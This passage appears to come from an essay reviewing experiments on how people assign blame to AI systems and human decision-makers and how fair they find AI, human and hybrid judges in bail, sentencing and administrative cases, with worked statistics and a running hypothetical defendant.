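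The scenarios in the other two experiments were set in a hospital, where an AI system classified Taylor as a non-critical patient. After an eight-hour wait, she either received medication or died. In the second experiment, her death raised blame for the hospital from 4.40 to 5.16, for the developer from 4.16 to 4.63, and for the AI system from 3.15 to 3.75. The third experiment added cases of kidney failure and racial discrimination, and the results were much the same. Across all three experiments, an ordinary explanation did not change blame for any party, while a discriminatory explanation mainly increased blame for the developer. The harm done affected blame for the user most.

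Lima and colleagues suggest that people blame each party for what it controls. Developers can influence the grounds on which a system decides, and users choose where to deploy it. If people think about bail in the same way, they would blame a biased score mainly on the company that built the tool, and a disastrous release mainly on the court that relied on it. But the user in the experiments was a hospital, and no doctor checked the AI's classification, so the results do not show how people would divide blame between a court and an individual judge.

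The results also make it less likely that people want justification only to decide whom to blame. Participants in the bail study tended to agree that AI programs should give reasons, yet ordinary reasons did not change blame in the hiring and hospital cases. Weller might want to know that a missed hearing had raised his score so that he could contest the score, whether or not he blamed the program. However, the explanations in the hiring and hospital cases were only one sentence long, and a detailed account of how a system reached its decision might have had more effect.

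All three experiments did support one finding from the bail study, that people think humans should make sure the decision is right. Participants thought the AI system had less responsibility for this than its developer or user. In the hiring case, the averages were 2.66 for the AI, 4.10 for the developer and 4.03 for the company. The bail study made a different comparison, between a human and a program in the same role.

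### An average can hide two opposite views of AI

Participants disagreed about whether it makes sense to blame a machine. Lima and colleagues sorted the reasons that 993 participants gave for their ratings. Those who pointed to the machine's part in the decision, or just called it responsible, blamed the AI about 1.8 points more than other participants did. Those who rejected the idea of blaming software blamed it about 1.4 points less, and those who stressed that humans had programmed it blamed it about a point less. Adding these categories to the statistical model raised the share of variation in blame for the AI that it explained from 3% to 44%. Part of this increase is expected, because someone who writes that software cannot be blamed is unlikely to give it a high score. Some participants may also have made up their reasons to fit their ratings.

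A similar split appears in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, in which participants rated the responsibility of a company, its AI and patients. The AI's average rating was 49, but the most common ratings were 0, 50 and 100. The AI's average in the bail study may also combine people who think a program can deserve blame with people who find the idea absurd. If so, "similar blame" for humans and AI describes the average rating better than it describes most participants' views.

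Experiments also differ on whether people blame an AI more or less than the humans involved. In the hiring and hospital cases, participants blamed the AI less than its user. In the first experiment of *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 participants gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and its user 45. They also thought that the AI had contributed more to the outcome and could better foresee it, and a fifth of them mentioned its autonomy when they explained their ratings. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite conflicting research on car crashes. In one experiment, people blamed an automated driver less than a human when both had made a mistake, and in another they blamed automated drivers more. The similar blame for human and AI bail judges may therefore depend on how the researchers described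 the cases.

### Where blame goes when a machine cannot pay

Many scholars worry that developers and users will escape responsibility if people blame the AI. The 2023 experiments give some reassurance, because participants who held the machine responsible blamed its developer slightly more than other participants did, and its user about as much. But Lima and colleagues asked participants to rate each party separately, so they could blame the AI without blaming the humans less, whereas a court that divides the cost of an injury has a fixed total to share out.

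Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases about accidents involving generative AI, such as a scam in which someone used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. Participants first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

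In 27% to 73% of the cases in which a participant had blamed the AI, depending on the method of calculation, some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user instead of the company. The wide range makes it hard to say how common this is, and none of the accidents involved a court. Still, the finding shows a problem that separate ratings cannot reveal. If an AI judge wrongly jailed Weller and the law did not let anyone hold the program liable, some people might put part of its share on Weller for missing his hearing, instead of on the officials who adopted the program.

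### What happens to the human's responsibility as AI does more

Unlike the bail study, recent experiments have also covered judgments of the human who acts on an AI's advice. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave each of 300 adults one of three accounts of a legal decision that went wrong because it gave too little weight to mitigating information. When AI played a small part, it only searched and organised documents for a human reviewer, who assessed the evidence. When it played a moderate part, it recommended a decision with reasons, and the reviewer could inspect the evidence and reject the recommendation. When it played a large part, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result.

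Participants rated the responsibility of the reviewer and the AI from 1 to 7. As the AI's role grew across the three versions, the reviewer's average rating fell from 5.56 to 4.44 to 3.87, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 to 4.76. In the last version, where the reviewer confirmed the AI's work, participants held the AI more responsible than the reviewer.

This bears on Elish's concern about a moral crumple zone, in which a human with little control absorbs the blame for a machine. People assigned the reviewer less responsibility when the reviewer had less to do, but they still assigned some, and we can't tell from a survey whether 3.87 was still more than the reviewer deserved. The experiment is also the clearest sign that "a judge advised by AI" is too broad a category for predicting public opinion. A judge who reads Weller's hospital letter and considers the score resembles the reviewer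 in the moderate version, while one who signs forty drafts in a morning is closer to the reviewer who only looks for procedural errors.

Liu and Li varied the AI's work, the reviewer's authority and the chances to intervene all at once, so the effect of each change cannot be separated. Their measure combines blame, legal responsibility, accountability and the duty to prevent mistakes, so it cannot isolate the demand for justification. No participant read about an AI that decided without a human. The researchers screened 318 people and kept 300, but they cannot tell from their records whether any of the other 18 had already been assigned an account. If people dropped out more often after reading one account than another, the three groups may not have been fully comparable. All the participants were aged 18 to 35 and lived in one city.

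Ratings of responsibility may not predict how people act on them. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) studied real choices with money at stake. Some participants chose between selfish and generous behaviour after reading advice from an AI, advice from a human, or no advice. Other participants could then pay to punish them. Unlike the judge in the bail study, these decision-makers could go against the advice.

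People punished selfish decision-makers less when advice had encouraged the selfishness than when there had been no advice, and more when they had ignored advice to be generous. They held selfish decision-makers somewhat more responsible for following an AI than for following a human, but did not punish them more severely. The size of these effects may not carry over to bail, because a judge who makes an honest mistake about Weller is not acting selfishly. Still, the experiment shows that the source of advice can change how responsible people consider a decision-maker without changing the punishment.

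## Experiments on how fair people find an AI judge that decides alone

People's ratings of human and AI judges differ more clearly on fairness than on blame or justification. In the two *Robot Court* experiments, Chen and colleagues found that Americans rate a procedure as less fair when an algorithm decides instead of a human, a difference they call the human-AI fairness gap. The human judges in these experiments had no advice from AI, so the experiments don't test how fair people find a judge who does.

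### How large the gap is

For the first experiment, in September 2020, a survey company recruited 1,710 adults to match the American population in age, gender, race and politics. Each of them read one of three stories about John Smith. One was the bail story about the marijuana in his car. In another, he went to arbitration to get a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudge on the lens. In the third, he had waved a gun at a bank teller, who died of a heart attack, and he faced five to fifteen years in prison for manslaughter. John lost in every story. He was refused the refund, denied bail or given the maximum sentence.

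The researchers also randomly varied whether the decision-maker was a human or an algorithm, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. At a hearing before the algorithm, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so anyone could work out how much each factor had mattered and what would have changed the result. John could therefore have reconstructed the reasons for the decision, though he was not necessarily given them. In the other version, the process was too complex to describe in simple terms.

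Participants rated how strongly they agreed that the procedure was fair, from 1 to 7. On average, they rated the algorithm 0.466 points lower than the human (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.66). A hearing raised the rating by 0.297 points and interpretability by 0.305. The kind of case mattered more. Participants rated a human judge's bail procedure about one point higher than a human arbitrator's refund procedure, perhaps because they distrust private arbitration.

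The experiment did not clearly show that people mind an AI judge more when someone's freedom is at stake or when the decision calls for moral judgment. The gap was 0.35 points for refunds, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for sentencing, but these differences were too small to distinguish from chance. This is only weak evidence that the gap is the same for all three kinds of decision. The estimated difference between bail and refunds has a standard error of 0.24, so the true difference could be as large as the gap itself.

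Chen and colleagues therefore ran a larger experiment in March 2021 with 5,086 participants and only the bail story. The gap was 0.578 points, with an interval from 0.48 to 0.68. A hearing added 0.287 points and interpretability 0.295, almost the same as before. The gap for bail is thus well established among Americans who read about a stranger's case. It is moderate, about a third of the standard deviation of the ratings, so many people who read about the AI judge gave a higher rating than the average for the human judge. The average rating for the AI judge was also slightly above the midpoint of the scale, even though John was refused bail.

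### What a hearing and an interpretable decision can make up for

Because the two remedies together are about as large as the gap, a court might use them to compensate for replacing a judge with an algorithm. Chen and colleagues call this algorithmic offsetting. With the figures from the second experiment, an AI judge that holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision compares with a human judge who does neither as follows:

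-0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 = 0.004

The two procedures scored the same. The researchers also compared the two groups of participants directly and found no significant difference. Each group had just over 600 people. The published standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.2 points either way, so the result rules out a large difference but not a small one.

If the human judge also holds a hearing and gives an interpretable decision, both sides gain and the AI judge is behind again:

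-0.578 + 0.287 + 0.295 - 0.287 - 0.295 = -0.578

This second sum assumes that each remedy raises an AI judge's rating as much as a human judge's. The experiments give no consistent reason to doubt this for interpretability, which helped the AI judge more than the human judge in the first experiment and slightly less in the second. The assumption is more doubtful for hearings. In the first experiment, a hearing raised the human judge's rating by 0.47 points and the AI judge's by only 0.13. In the second, the gains were 0.36 and 0.23. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that they have no evidence of one. But the AI judge gained less in both experiments. Averaging the two differences, with more weight on the more precise experiment, gives 0.17 points, with an interval from about 0 to 0.35. A hearing clearly improves the AI judge's rating, though probably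 by less than it improves a human judge's.

This problem does not affect the first sum. If a hearing adds less to an AI judge's rating than to a human judge's, the gap must have been smaller than average in the cases without a hearing, and the two corrections cancel out. The sum would be wrong only if hearings and interpretability interacted differently for the two kinds of judge, for example if people took an AI judge's hearing seriously only when they could also understand its decision.

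The next table gives an estimated average rating for each version of the bail story, calculated from the separate effects in the second experiment. The estimates assume that a hearing has the same effect on ratings with or without interpretability.

| Decision-maker | Neither | Hearing only | Interpretable only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.42 | 4.78 | 4.77 | 5.12 |
| AI judge | 3.95 | 4.17 | 4.21 | 4.43 |

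The relevant comparison depends on how the court decides now. A federal judge may not order detention without a hearing, so a human judge who offers neither a hearing nor an interpretable decision is a poor stand-in for that court. But few judges decide by flowchart, so the most realistic comparison may be between a human judge who offers only a hearing and an AI judge that offers both a hearing and an interpretable decision. In that comparison, the AI judge is still rated about 0.3 points less fair. It is rated about 0.7 points less fair than a human judge who offers both. The choice of tool also matters, since the Public Safety Assessment is interpretable in this sense and COMPAS, whose weights are undisclosed, is not.

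About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, which probably made hearings look less valuable than they would to someone paying attention. On the other hand, participants had only the researchers' word that the algorithm could evaluate John's credibility and emotions. Chen and colleagues warn that a government could exploit the same effect to raise ratings of fairness without benefiting defendants, by holding long hearings that never change the outcome or giving soothing but untrue explanations.

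### Doubts about accuracy and thoroughness

Procedural justice theory stresses voice, so people might object mainly that a computer cannot listen. To test this, the researchers asked four more questions after the fairness rating. Participants rated the decision-maker's thoroughness, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good opportunity to make his arguments. They also estimated what percentage of the time the decision-maker was right.

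The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular belief accounts for. If the whole gap came from doubts about accuracy, people who thought the human and the algorithm equally accurate would rate them equally fair. The gap in the bail experiment was 0.594 points in this analysis, and the table shows how much of it each belief accounted for.

| Belief | Points | Share of the gap |
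|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.174 | 29.3% |
| Thoroughness | 0.162 | 27.3% |
| Understanding of John's perspective | 0.071 | 12.0% |
| John's opportunity to speak | 0.012 | 2.0% |

Beliefs about John's opportunity to speak explain little of the difference between the two judges' ratings. Hearings still matter, since a hearing raised the ratings of both judges. People seem to rate the AI judge lower mostly because they expect it to make more mistakes and to overlook more of the case.

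The thoroughness result links perceived fairness to how closely the judge examines the case. In Weller's case, people would be right to suspect that an AI judge overlooks things, because COMPAS cannot take his hospital letter into account.

These percentages are less certain than the gap itself. The researchers randomly assigned which judge each participant read about, but not what the participant believed about that judge. Someone who dislikes computers might rate the algorithm as both unfair and inaccurate without either opinion causing the other. The researchers adjusted for participants' trust in legal authorities, but not for their attitudes to technology. The order of the questions is another weakness, because people who had just called the procedure unfair may have lowered their estimate of its accuracy to justify that answer.

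Chen and colleagues suggest that the gap could shrink or even reverse where records show that algorithms decide more accurately. Participants read a claim of accuracy in both versions of the bail story and still trusted the algorithm less, so a claim alone does not seem to be enough. Convincing records would also be hard to produce for bail because data on jailed defendants are missing.

### Reasons that mention the person's own case

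A court could also have the AI judge write reasons to show that it considered the facts. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, tested this with 4,250 people in Germany. They used cases from public administration instead of the courts: an Afghan asylum seeker wanted to move to a reception centre near his sister, a mother applied for a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applied for a master's course in psychology.

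Each participant read all three cases, always with the same kind of decision-maker and the same kind of reasons. Officials' decisions came in signed letters, while automated decisions came in unsigned letters that began by stating that the decision was fully automated. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how fair the result was and how fairly the applicant was treated, and the researchers averaged the two ratings. The table shows how much each kind of reason raised the average across the three cases, compared with a letter that gave only the result.

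| Kind of reason | Example from the daycare case | Gain for a human decision | Gain for an automated decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference to the rules | The authority applied the relevant regulations | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General rule | Places depend on the capacity of the chosen centres | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Counterfactual | An offer would have been possible if the mother had considered centres further away | 0.74 | 1.10 |
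| Causal | The centres that the mother chose have no free places | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Reasons about the applicant's own case raised ratings of automated decisions more than ratings of human ones, which narrowed the gap between them. The gap was more than 0.47 points when participants saw no reason, a reference to the rules or a general rule. It fell to 0.21 with a counterfactual reason and 0.17 with a causal one. Participants rated an automated decision with a causal reason about 0.6 points higher than a human decision with no reason.

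The gap fell below 0.1 points in the university case. In the asylum case it was around 0.2, which was not statistically significant but may well be real. In the daycare case it remained significant, at 0.26 with a causal reason and 0.36 with a counterfactual one.

Interpretability did not narrow the gap in this way in the bail experiments, possibly because the American participants read only that John could work out how the decision was made, whereas the German participants saw the reason itself. A sentence about the applicant's own circumstances may reassure people that a program took them into account, which people may already assume an official would do. Henning and Langenbach did not measure thoroughness, so this explanation is a guess. The difference could also come from the country, the lower stakes or the kind of decision.

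Reasons thus seem to affect perceived fairness more than blame. In the hiring and hospital experiments by Lima and colleagues, ordinary explanations left blame unchanged. But even an uninformative reason can raise fairness ratings. Telling applicants that the authority had followed "applicable regulations" raised the ratings of both human and automated decisions, although it gave them no information about their case.

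A causal reason for Weller might be that he missed a hearing last year and has lived in the county for only four months. A counterfactual reason might be that he would have received bail if he had attended the hearing. Both could be true and make the decision seem fairer to an outsider. But Weller would also see from them exactly what the program had left out, which might make the decision seem less fair to him.

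### People expect a computer to convict on less evidence

One reason people are suspicious of AI judges may be that they believe such judges are harsh. In the six experiments of *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*, English, Denison and Friedman (2022) asked 2,664 Americans to predict what human and computer judges would do with the same limited evidence. In the first four experiments, the Blue Bus Company was accused of running over a woman's dog.

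Some participants learned that 85% of the buses in the area belonged to the company, which is a base rate, a fact about a whole group. Others learned that a witness who was right 85% of the time had seen a blue bus, which is evidence about the particular accident. In several of the experiments, each participant considered both kinds of evidence. People usually give the witness more weight, even when the percentages are identical.

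Participants expected a computer judge to be more likely than a human judge to find against the company, whichever kind of evidence it had. In the second experiment, they rated the likelihood at 5.30 out of 7 for a computer judge and 4.61 for a human judge. Participants who imagined deciding the case themselves rated their own likelihood at 4.36, close to the rating for the human judge.

The fifth experiment tested whether computers seem harsh only because people expect them to act on whatever evidence they have. In the scenario, a taxi had either run over a woman or rushed an injured woman to hospital. Participants expected the computer to be more willing than the human to decide on thin evidence in both situations. The difference was larger for punishing the taxi company (0.88 points) than for rewarding it (0.50 points), so participants seem to expect computers to be punitive as well as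 hasty.

In the same experiment, participants expected a human judge to distinguish between a witness and a base rate, but a computer to treat them much alike. This effect had not appeared in the first four experiments, which used cartoon pictures. English and colleagues traced its absence to the pictures in the sixth experiment, where the effect appeared again when they left the pictures out. The finding is therefore less robust than the expectation of harshness, which appeared with and without pictures.

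It is still relevant to bail. Weller's COMPAS score is based on a pattern in a group of past defendants, while his letter is evidence about him alone. People who think a computer cannot tell these kinds of information apart have a specific reason to doubt that it examined his case properly. But unlike a trial over a dead dog, a bail decision requires the judge to predict what Weller will do. Information about similar defendants is a legitimate part of that prediction, although it would be troubling as the only proof of guilt.

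These beliefs about computers may not match how a tool behaves, which depends largely on its cut-off. People may still want other offenders to face the severity they expect from computers. In *Perceptions of Justice* (2025), survey participants read about people who left dog waste on public roads or lit fires in dry areas. Overall, they expected the same punishment to deter more if AI imposed it than if a judge did.

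### Choosing between a human and an algorithm with money at stake

All these participants judged someone else's case. Economists have also let people choose who makes a decision about their own earnings, and there people favoured the algorithm much more. In *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024), an online experiment, 192 participants, nearly all students, earned tokens through a coin toss, a counting task and a short intelligence test. The researchers then paired them up and asked each person whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute the pair's tokens. If the two disagreed, chance determined whose choice counted. Everyone did this six times with different partners, and one round determined their pay.

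The human was another participant who had no stake in the result and was told to decide fairly. The algorithm drew on a survey of 506 people about how to divide such earnings fairly. If 76% of them would have left a division unchanged, the algorithm left it unchanged with 76% probability.

Participants picked the algorithm in 63.25% of their choices. The researchers suspected that people would want an algorithm mainly to avoid a biased human, so in another version they revealed which of two paintings each person preferred, a trivial fact that can lead people to favour their own group. This barely changed the algorithm's share, which was 63.89%. Participants who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to pick the human.

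Participants saw the results only after making all six choices. On seven-point scales, they rated the human decisions about a quarter of a point higher for both satisfaction and fairness, after the researchers adjusted for how the money was divided. Getting the decision-maker they had asked for made no detectable difference.

The algorithm also had a flaw that the adjustment removes. It decided separately about each kind of token, so 13% of its decisions followed no consistent principle of fairness, compared with 3% of the human ones. An inconsistent decision lowered the fairness rating by 1.38 points. The extra inconsistency would therefore have cost the algorithm another 0.14 points on average:

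(0.13 - 0.03) × 1.38 = 0.14

The remaining advantage for humans is not very robust. When Chugunova and Luhan added participants who had no choice of decision-maker and used a different statistical model, the difference fell to 0.12 points for fairness and 0.17 for satisfaction. Neither difference was significant at the 5% level.

The experiment in Locci and Massoni (2025) was more like a court because people who had broken a rule chose who would punish them. In each round, four members of a group received 200 points each and decided how many to contribute to a common project. Each point contributed earned the four members two points in total but returned only half a point to the contributor, so each member had an incentive to contribute less. Anyone who contributed less than 200 points was penalized by either a computer or a fifth member acting as judge.

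When the computer and the human had to follow the same table of penalties, choosing between them could not change the result. In another version, someone who had contributed 100 points could lose either 95 or 150. The computer picked one at random, while the human could choose. When the penalty was uncertain in this way, people who had committed serious violations preferred the computer. They may have feared that an angry human would pick the heavier penalty, whereas the computer gave them an even chance of the lighter one.

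People who had received a penalty generally rated it as equally fair whether it came from a human or a computer. The exception was the lighter penalty from a human who had been free to choose, which they rated as fairer than the same penalty from the computer. Choosing the lighter penalty when a harsher one is possible shows mercy, which a computer drawing at random cannot do. People rated only the punisher they had picked, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

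People may also turn to algorithms to avoid punishing anyone themselves. Markussen, Putterman and Wang (2023) studied a choice between punishment by fellow players and formal enforcement. They report that when information about others' behaviour was unreliable, reluctance to punish in person may have led people to favour rule-based and algorithmic enforcement, even if it was just as prone to error.

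### Why ratings and choices point in different directions

In Chugunova and Luhan's study, the same people chose the algorithm and then rated its decisions lower, with their own earnings at stake both times. These results don't support the idea that people complain about algorithms in surveys but want them when money is at stake. Algorithms can also be popular when no real money is at stake. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) found that consumers preferred an algorithm to a human for decisions about them in a range of scenarios, mainly because of cost, speed and accuracy.

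The format of the question probably explains some of the difference. People asked to choose between an algorithm and a human see both options and can weigh the algorithm's strengths against the human's weaknesses. Participants in the bail experiments read about only one judge. Those who read about the algorithm may have compared it with an ideal judge who listens patiently and reads everything, rather than a tired one with forty cases to decide that morning.

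The human alternative to the algorithm also differed between the experiments. John Smith's judge was very experienced and predicted risk accurately. In the redistribution experiment, the only human option was an anonymous participant with no special training, while the algorithm reflected the views of several hundred people. Participants who chose the algorithm may have done so because they preferred the opinion of a crowd to that of one stranger. The researchers found no link between participants' attitudes to risk and their choices, which counts somewhat against the idea that they were only avoiding the risk of an eccentric individual.

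Timing also matters, because people made their choices before they knew the result and gave their ratings afterwards. In the redistribution experiment, losing tokens lowered the fairness rating by 0.9 points, far more than having an algorithm decide. John Smith was refused bail in every version of his story, so the bail experiments don't show whether the gap would be the same if the AI had released him.

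Finally, people's choices depend on what they expect to get as well as on what they consider fair. Serious rule violators had good reason to want a computer that might let them off lightly, whatever they thought of its procedure. Defendants could reason the same way. Weller would do better with a human judge who might read his letter, while a defendant with a low score and a local judge known for refusing bail would do better with the program. That defendant might choose the program even if he thought a computer should not decide whether he went to jail.

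## Experiments on whether a human reviewer restores perceived fairness

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues published two experiments, with 7,651 participants, on whether people find it as fair for a human judge to decide with an algorithm's advice as to decide alone. The *Robot Court* experiments did not cover judges who take such advice.

### A brief review was enough to close the gap

Participants evaluated decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Chen and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to read one of five versions. In one version, an algorithm decided alone. In the other four, a human judge made the final decision, either with or without an algorithm's recommendation, and after either a thorough or a brief review of the case.

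Participants again rated the AI judge as less fair than the human judge. This gap disappeared when a human judge reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was brief. Suppose the judge in Weller's case looks at the file for a minute, sees the score of 7 and the words "deny bail", and signs. The result suggests that the public would find that decision about as fair as one made by a judge who never saw a score.

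Even a brief review by a human judge seems to improve perceived fairness as much as a hearing and an interpretable decision did together in the *Robot Court* bail experiment, although no single experiment has compared all three remedies.

The experiments could still have missed a small difference, and a rough estimate shows how small. The ratings in the earlier bail experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. If the new ratings varied as much, and a fifth of the participants (about 1,530 people) read each version, the margin of error for the difference between two versions would be:

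1.96 × 1.7 × √(2 / 1,530) = 0.12

That margin is about a fifth of the 0.578-point gap in the earlier experiment, so a large remaining gap would have been detected. The evidence on bail alone is probably less precise. If a third of the participants read about bail, the margin would be about 0.21 points, and more than a third of the gap could remain undetected.

Smaller studies had similar results. In *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026) asked 264 people to evaluate a legal decision and told each of them that it came from a human, an AI or both together. Participants rated the AI's decision less fair than the human's, both in its procedure and in how it treated the people involved, but rated the joint decision about as fair as the human's. With about 88 people in each group, though, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 standard deviations, almost as large as the whole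 gap for bail. *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines* (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, 2023) mentions an older bail study by Simmons, whose 600 participants found a judge's decision equally fair with or without the help of a "computer program".

### Do people not care about the review, or can they not judge it?

The success of such a brief review is puzzling. In the *Robot Court* experiments, beliefs about thoroughness accounted for more than a quarter of the gap in perceived fairness, so one would expect people to give a judge who hardly looks at the case a lower fairness rating.

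Participants may not care how long the judge takes, as long as a human has the last word. Or they may care but be unable to tell what "brief" means. Few people know how long a judge normally spends on a bail decision, and a participant who reads only about a brief review has nothing to compare it with. Someone who saw a brief and a thorough review side by side might rate them very differently.

The experiments by Chen and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, because both predict that people who see only one version will rate thorough and brief review the same. The experiments can test whether the algorithm contributes to this result, because the judge without an algorithm also reviewed the case either thoroughly or briefly. If a brief review lowered the ratings of that judge but not of the judge with an algorithm, people would seem to think that the algorithm makes up for the judge's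 haste. If it lowered neither, the algorithm would not be the reason people rate thorough and brief review the same.

Researchers could show the same person both reviews to test whether participants don't care about a hasty review or just have nothing to compare it with. But the contrast would reveal what the researchers are interested in, and participants may react to it for that reason alone. It would be less obtrusive to ask each participant how thoroughly the judge examined the case. If participants rate the hasty judge as less thorough but equally fair, they have noticed the haste and do not mind it. If they rate both judges as equally thorough, they have not registered the word "brief".

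Hermstrüwer and Langenbach provide some indirect evidence. They asked 1,598 Americans about three decisions outside the courts: whether police should search everyone in a small area for weapons, whether a school should admit an applicant, and where immigration officials should place a refugee. Each participant read all three scenarios, with the same decision procedure in each, and did not learn the outcome of any case.

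The experiment compared four procedures. In the first, a human decided without an algorithm. In the second, the algorithm decided and no human could override it. In the other two, an official received the algorithm's assessment and was free to depart from it. One group read that the official would "always" analyse the case as well. The other read that the decision would usually rest on the algorithm alone and that the official would analyse only some cases. The table shows the average fairness ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

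| Procedure | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, and a human always analyses the case | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, and a human sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants rated the procedure with constant human analysis 0.36 points higher than the one with occasional analysis, although no participant saw both. People can therefore respond to the amount of human work without a comparison, at least when the description is explicit. A participant who reads that the official usually relies on the algorithm alone knows that most cases get no human analysis. The word "brief" is much less informative, because the judge may still have read everything that matters.

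The two studies agree more closely on whether a little human involvement can raise an automated procedure to the level of a human one. With occasional analysis, the average was 0.05 points below that of a human alone, a difference well within the range of chance. The exception was school admissions, where occasional analysis scored 0.29 points lower than an admissions board without an algorithm, a statistically significant difference. The researchers point out that this scenario used a board instead of a single official, which may have made the human procedure look especially good. Still, the exception shows that a little human involvement is not always enough.

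Equal fairness ratings can also result from opposing reactions that cancel out. Participants expected occasional analysis to be at least as accurate as a human alone (5.01 against 4.90 on a seven-point scale). When the researchers compared participants with the same expectations of accuracy, occasional analysis was rated less fair than a human alone, though the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.067). Some people may dislike an official leaving most of the work to a machine but accept the procedure because they think the machine makes fewer mistakes. The same balance could explain why a briefly reviewed recommendation seems as fair as an ordinary judge's decision, but not why a thorough review would seem no fairer than a brief one, since the judge has the algorithm's help in both.

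### A judge who relies on the tool completely

An experiment on bail and sentencing also suggests that people notice how much of the judging the human does. In *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White participants. Half read about bail and half about sentencing. The judge they read about relied fully on personal expertise, considered an AI tool alongside that expertise, or relied fully on the tool.

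This experiment had no AI judge, because even the judge who relied fully on the tool was a human making the decision. It did compare two advised judges who differed in how much they thought for themselves. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 5, giving an average of 3.44 to the judge who used only expertise, 3.35 to the judge who used both expertise and the tool, and 3.21 to the judge who relied fully on the tool. All of these differences were statistically significant.

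The differences in perceived fairness look small, partly because of how Fine and colleagues measured it. Only one of the four items in their scale was about the judge in the story. The other three were about judges in general, such as whether they consider the views of all sides, and one short story is unlikely to change people's opinions about that. Participants also chose words that fitted the judge from a list of positive, neutral and negative ones, and the differences on this measure were much larger. In the bail story, positive words outnumbered negative ones by an average of 6.97 for the judge who relied on expertise alone, 5.81 for the judge who used both expertise and the tool, and 2.08 for the judge who followed the tool.

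Fairness ratings of the two advised judges differ by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference between constant and occasional analysis in the study by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach is about the same size. Two experiments in which each person saw only one version thus found a modest effect of human involvement, while Chen and colleagues found none.

The studies may disagree because they described the human's role differently. A judge who relies fully on a tool has not judged the case, and an official who sometimes analyses cases has not looked at most of them, whereas a judge who reviews a case briefly has at least considered it. People may care whether a human thought about the case but care little about how long it took. One participant in the study by Fine and colleagues accepted AI "as long as their own expertise and thoughts are the main reasonings". This is a single comment,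 but it concerns the judge's reasons rather than the time spent.

Researchers could test this with two judges who each spend one minute on Weller's case, one reading the hospital letter and the other looking only at the score. If people rate the first judge as fairer, they care about what the judge reviews, and "brief" doesn't describe their objection well.

### Black liberals were less reassured

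Chen and colleagues report that having a human judge decide with AI advice closed the gap in perceived fairness completely among White and conservative participants, but only partly among Black liberals.

In earlier presentations, Chen and colleagues described the racial difference in other terms. In September 2025, with one experiment of more than 4,800 observations, they reported that the gap was smaller among Black participants than among White participants. In March 2026, with more than 7,400 observations, they reported that Black participants rated the hybrid court as less fair than White participants did.

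All three statements can be true at once. In an invented example, White participants rate a human judge 5.0, an AI judge 4.4 and a hybrid court 5.0, while Black liberals rate them 4.6, 4.3 and 4.4. The gap between the human and AI judges is then 0.3 points among Black liberals and 0.6 among White participants. Black liberals also rate the hybrid court lower, and it closes only a third of their gap. The changing emphasis is still a reason for caution. Dividing participants by both race and politics creates many small groups, some of which will differ by chance. A remaining gap is also easy to miss in a small group, so the complete effect among conservatives may be weak evidence about Black conservatives.

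Adding a human helps only if people trust that human. In Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's police scenario, participants rated an officer alone no fairer than the algorithm alone, and the researchers suggest that police violence has eroded public trust in officers. Many Black Americans have similar doubts about courts. Fine and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 84% of Black adults said that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than White people. People who hold this view could expect a judge who can override an algorithm's score to bring back the bias that the score was supposed to remove.

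Some evidence supports this worry. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach cite research by Green and Chen in which people who saw a risk score before a bail decision were more likely to depart from it against Black defendants and in favor of White ones. They also describe a traffic enforcement experiment by Miller and Keiser, in which Black participants preferred automatic cameras to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force had too few Black officers.

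But distrust of human judges would also make an AI judge look better by comparison, and other studies differ on how Black Americans see such systems. Fine and colleagues conclude that Black participants found AI-assisted decisions fairer than White and Hispanic participants did, but their figures for bail do not support this.

| Judge in the bail story | Black participants | Hispanic participants | White participants |
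|---|---|---|---|
| Relied on expertise | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Used expertise and AI | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Relied on AI | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |

Black participants rated the judge who relied on AI lower than Hispanic or White participants did. Their ratings also dropped the most when the judge relied on AI rather than expertise, by 0.39 points, compared with 0.15 among Hispanic participants and 0.23 among White participants. Each number comes from only about 100 people, so differences of less than about 0.15 points could easily be due to chance.

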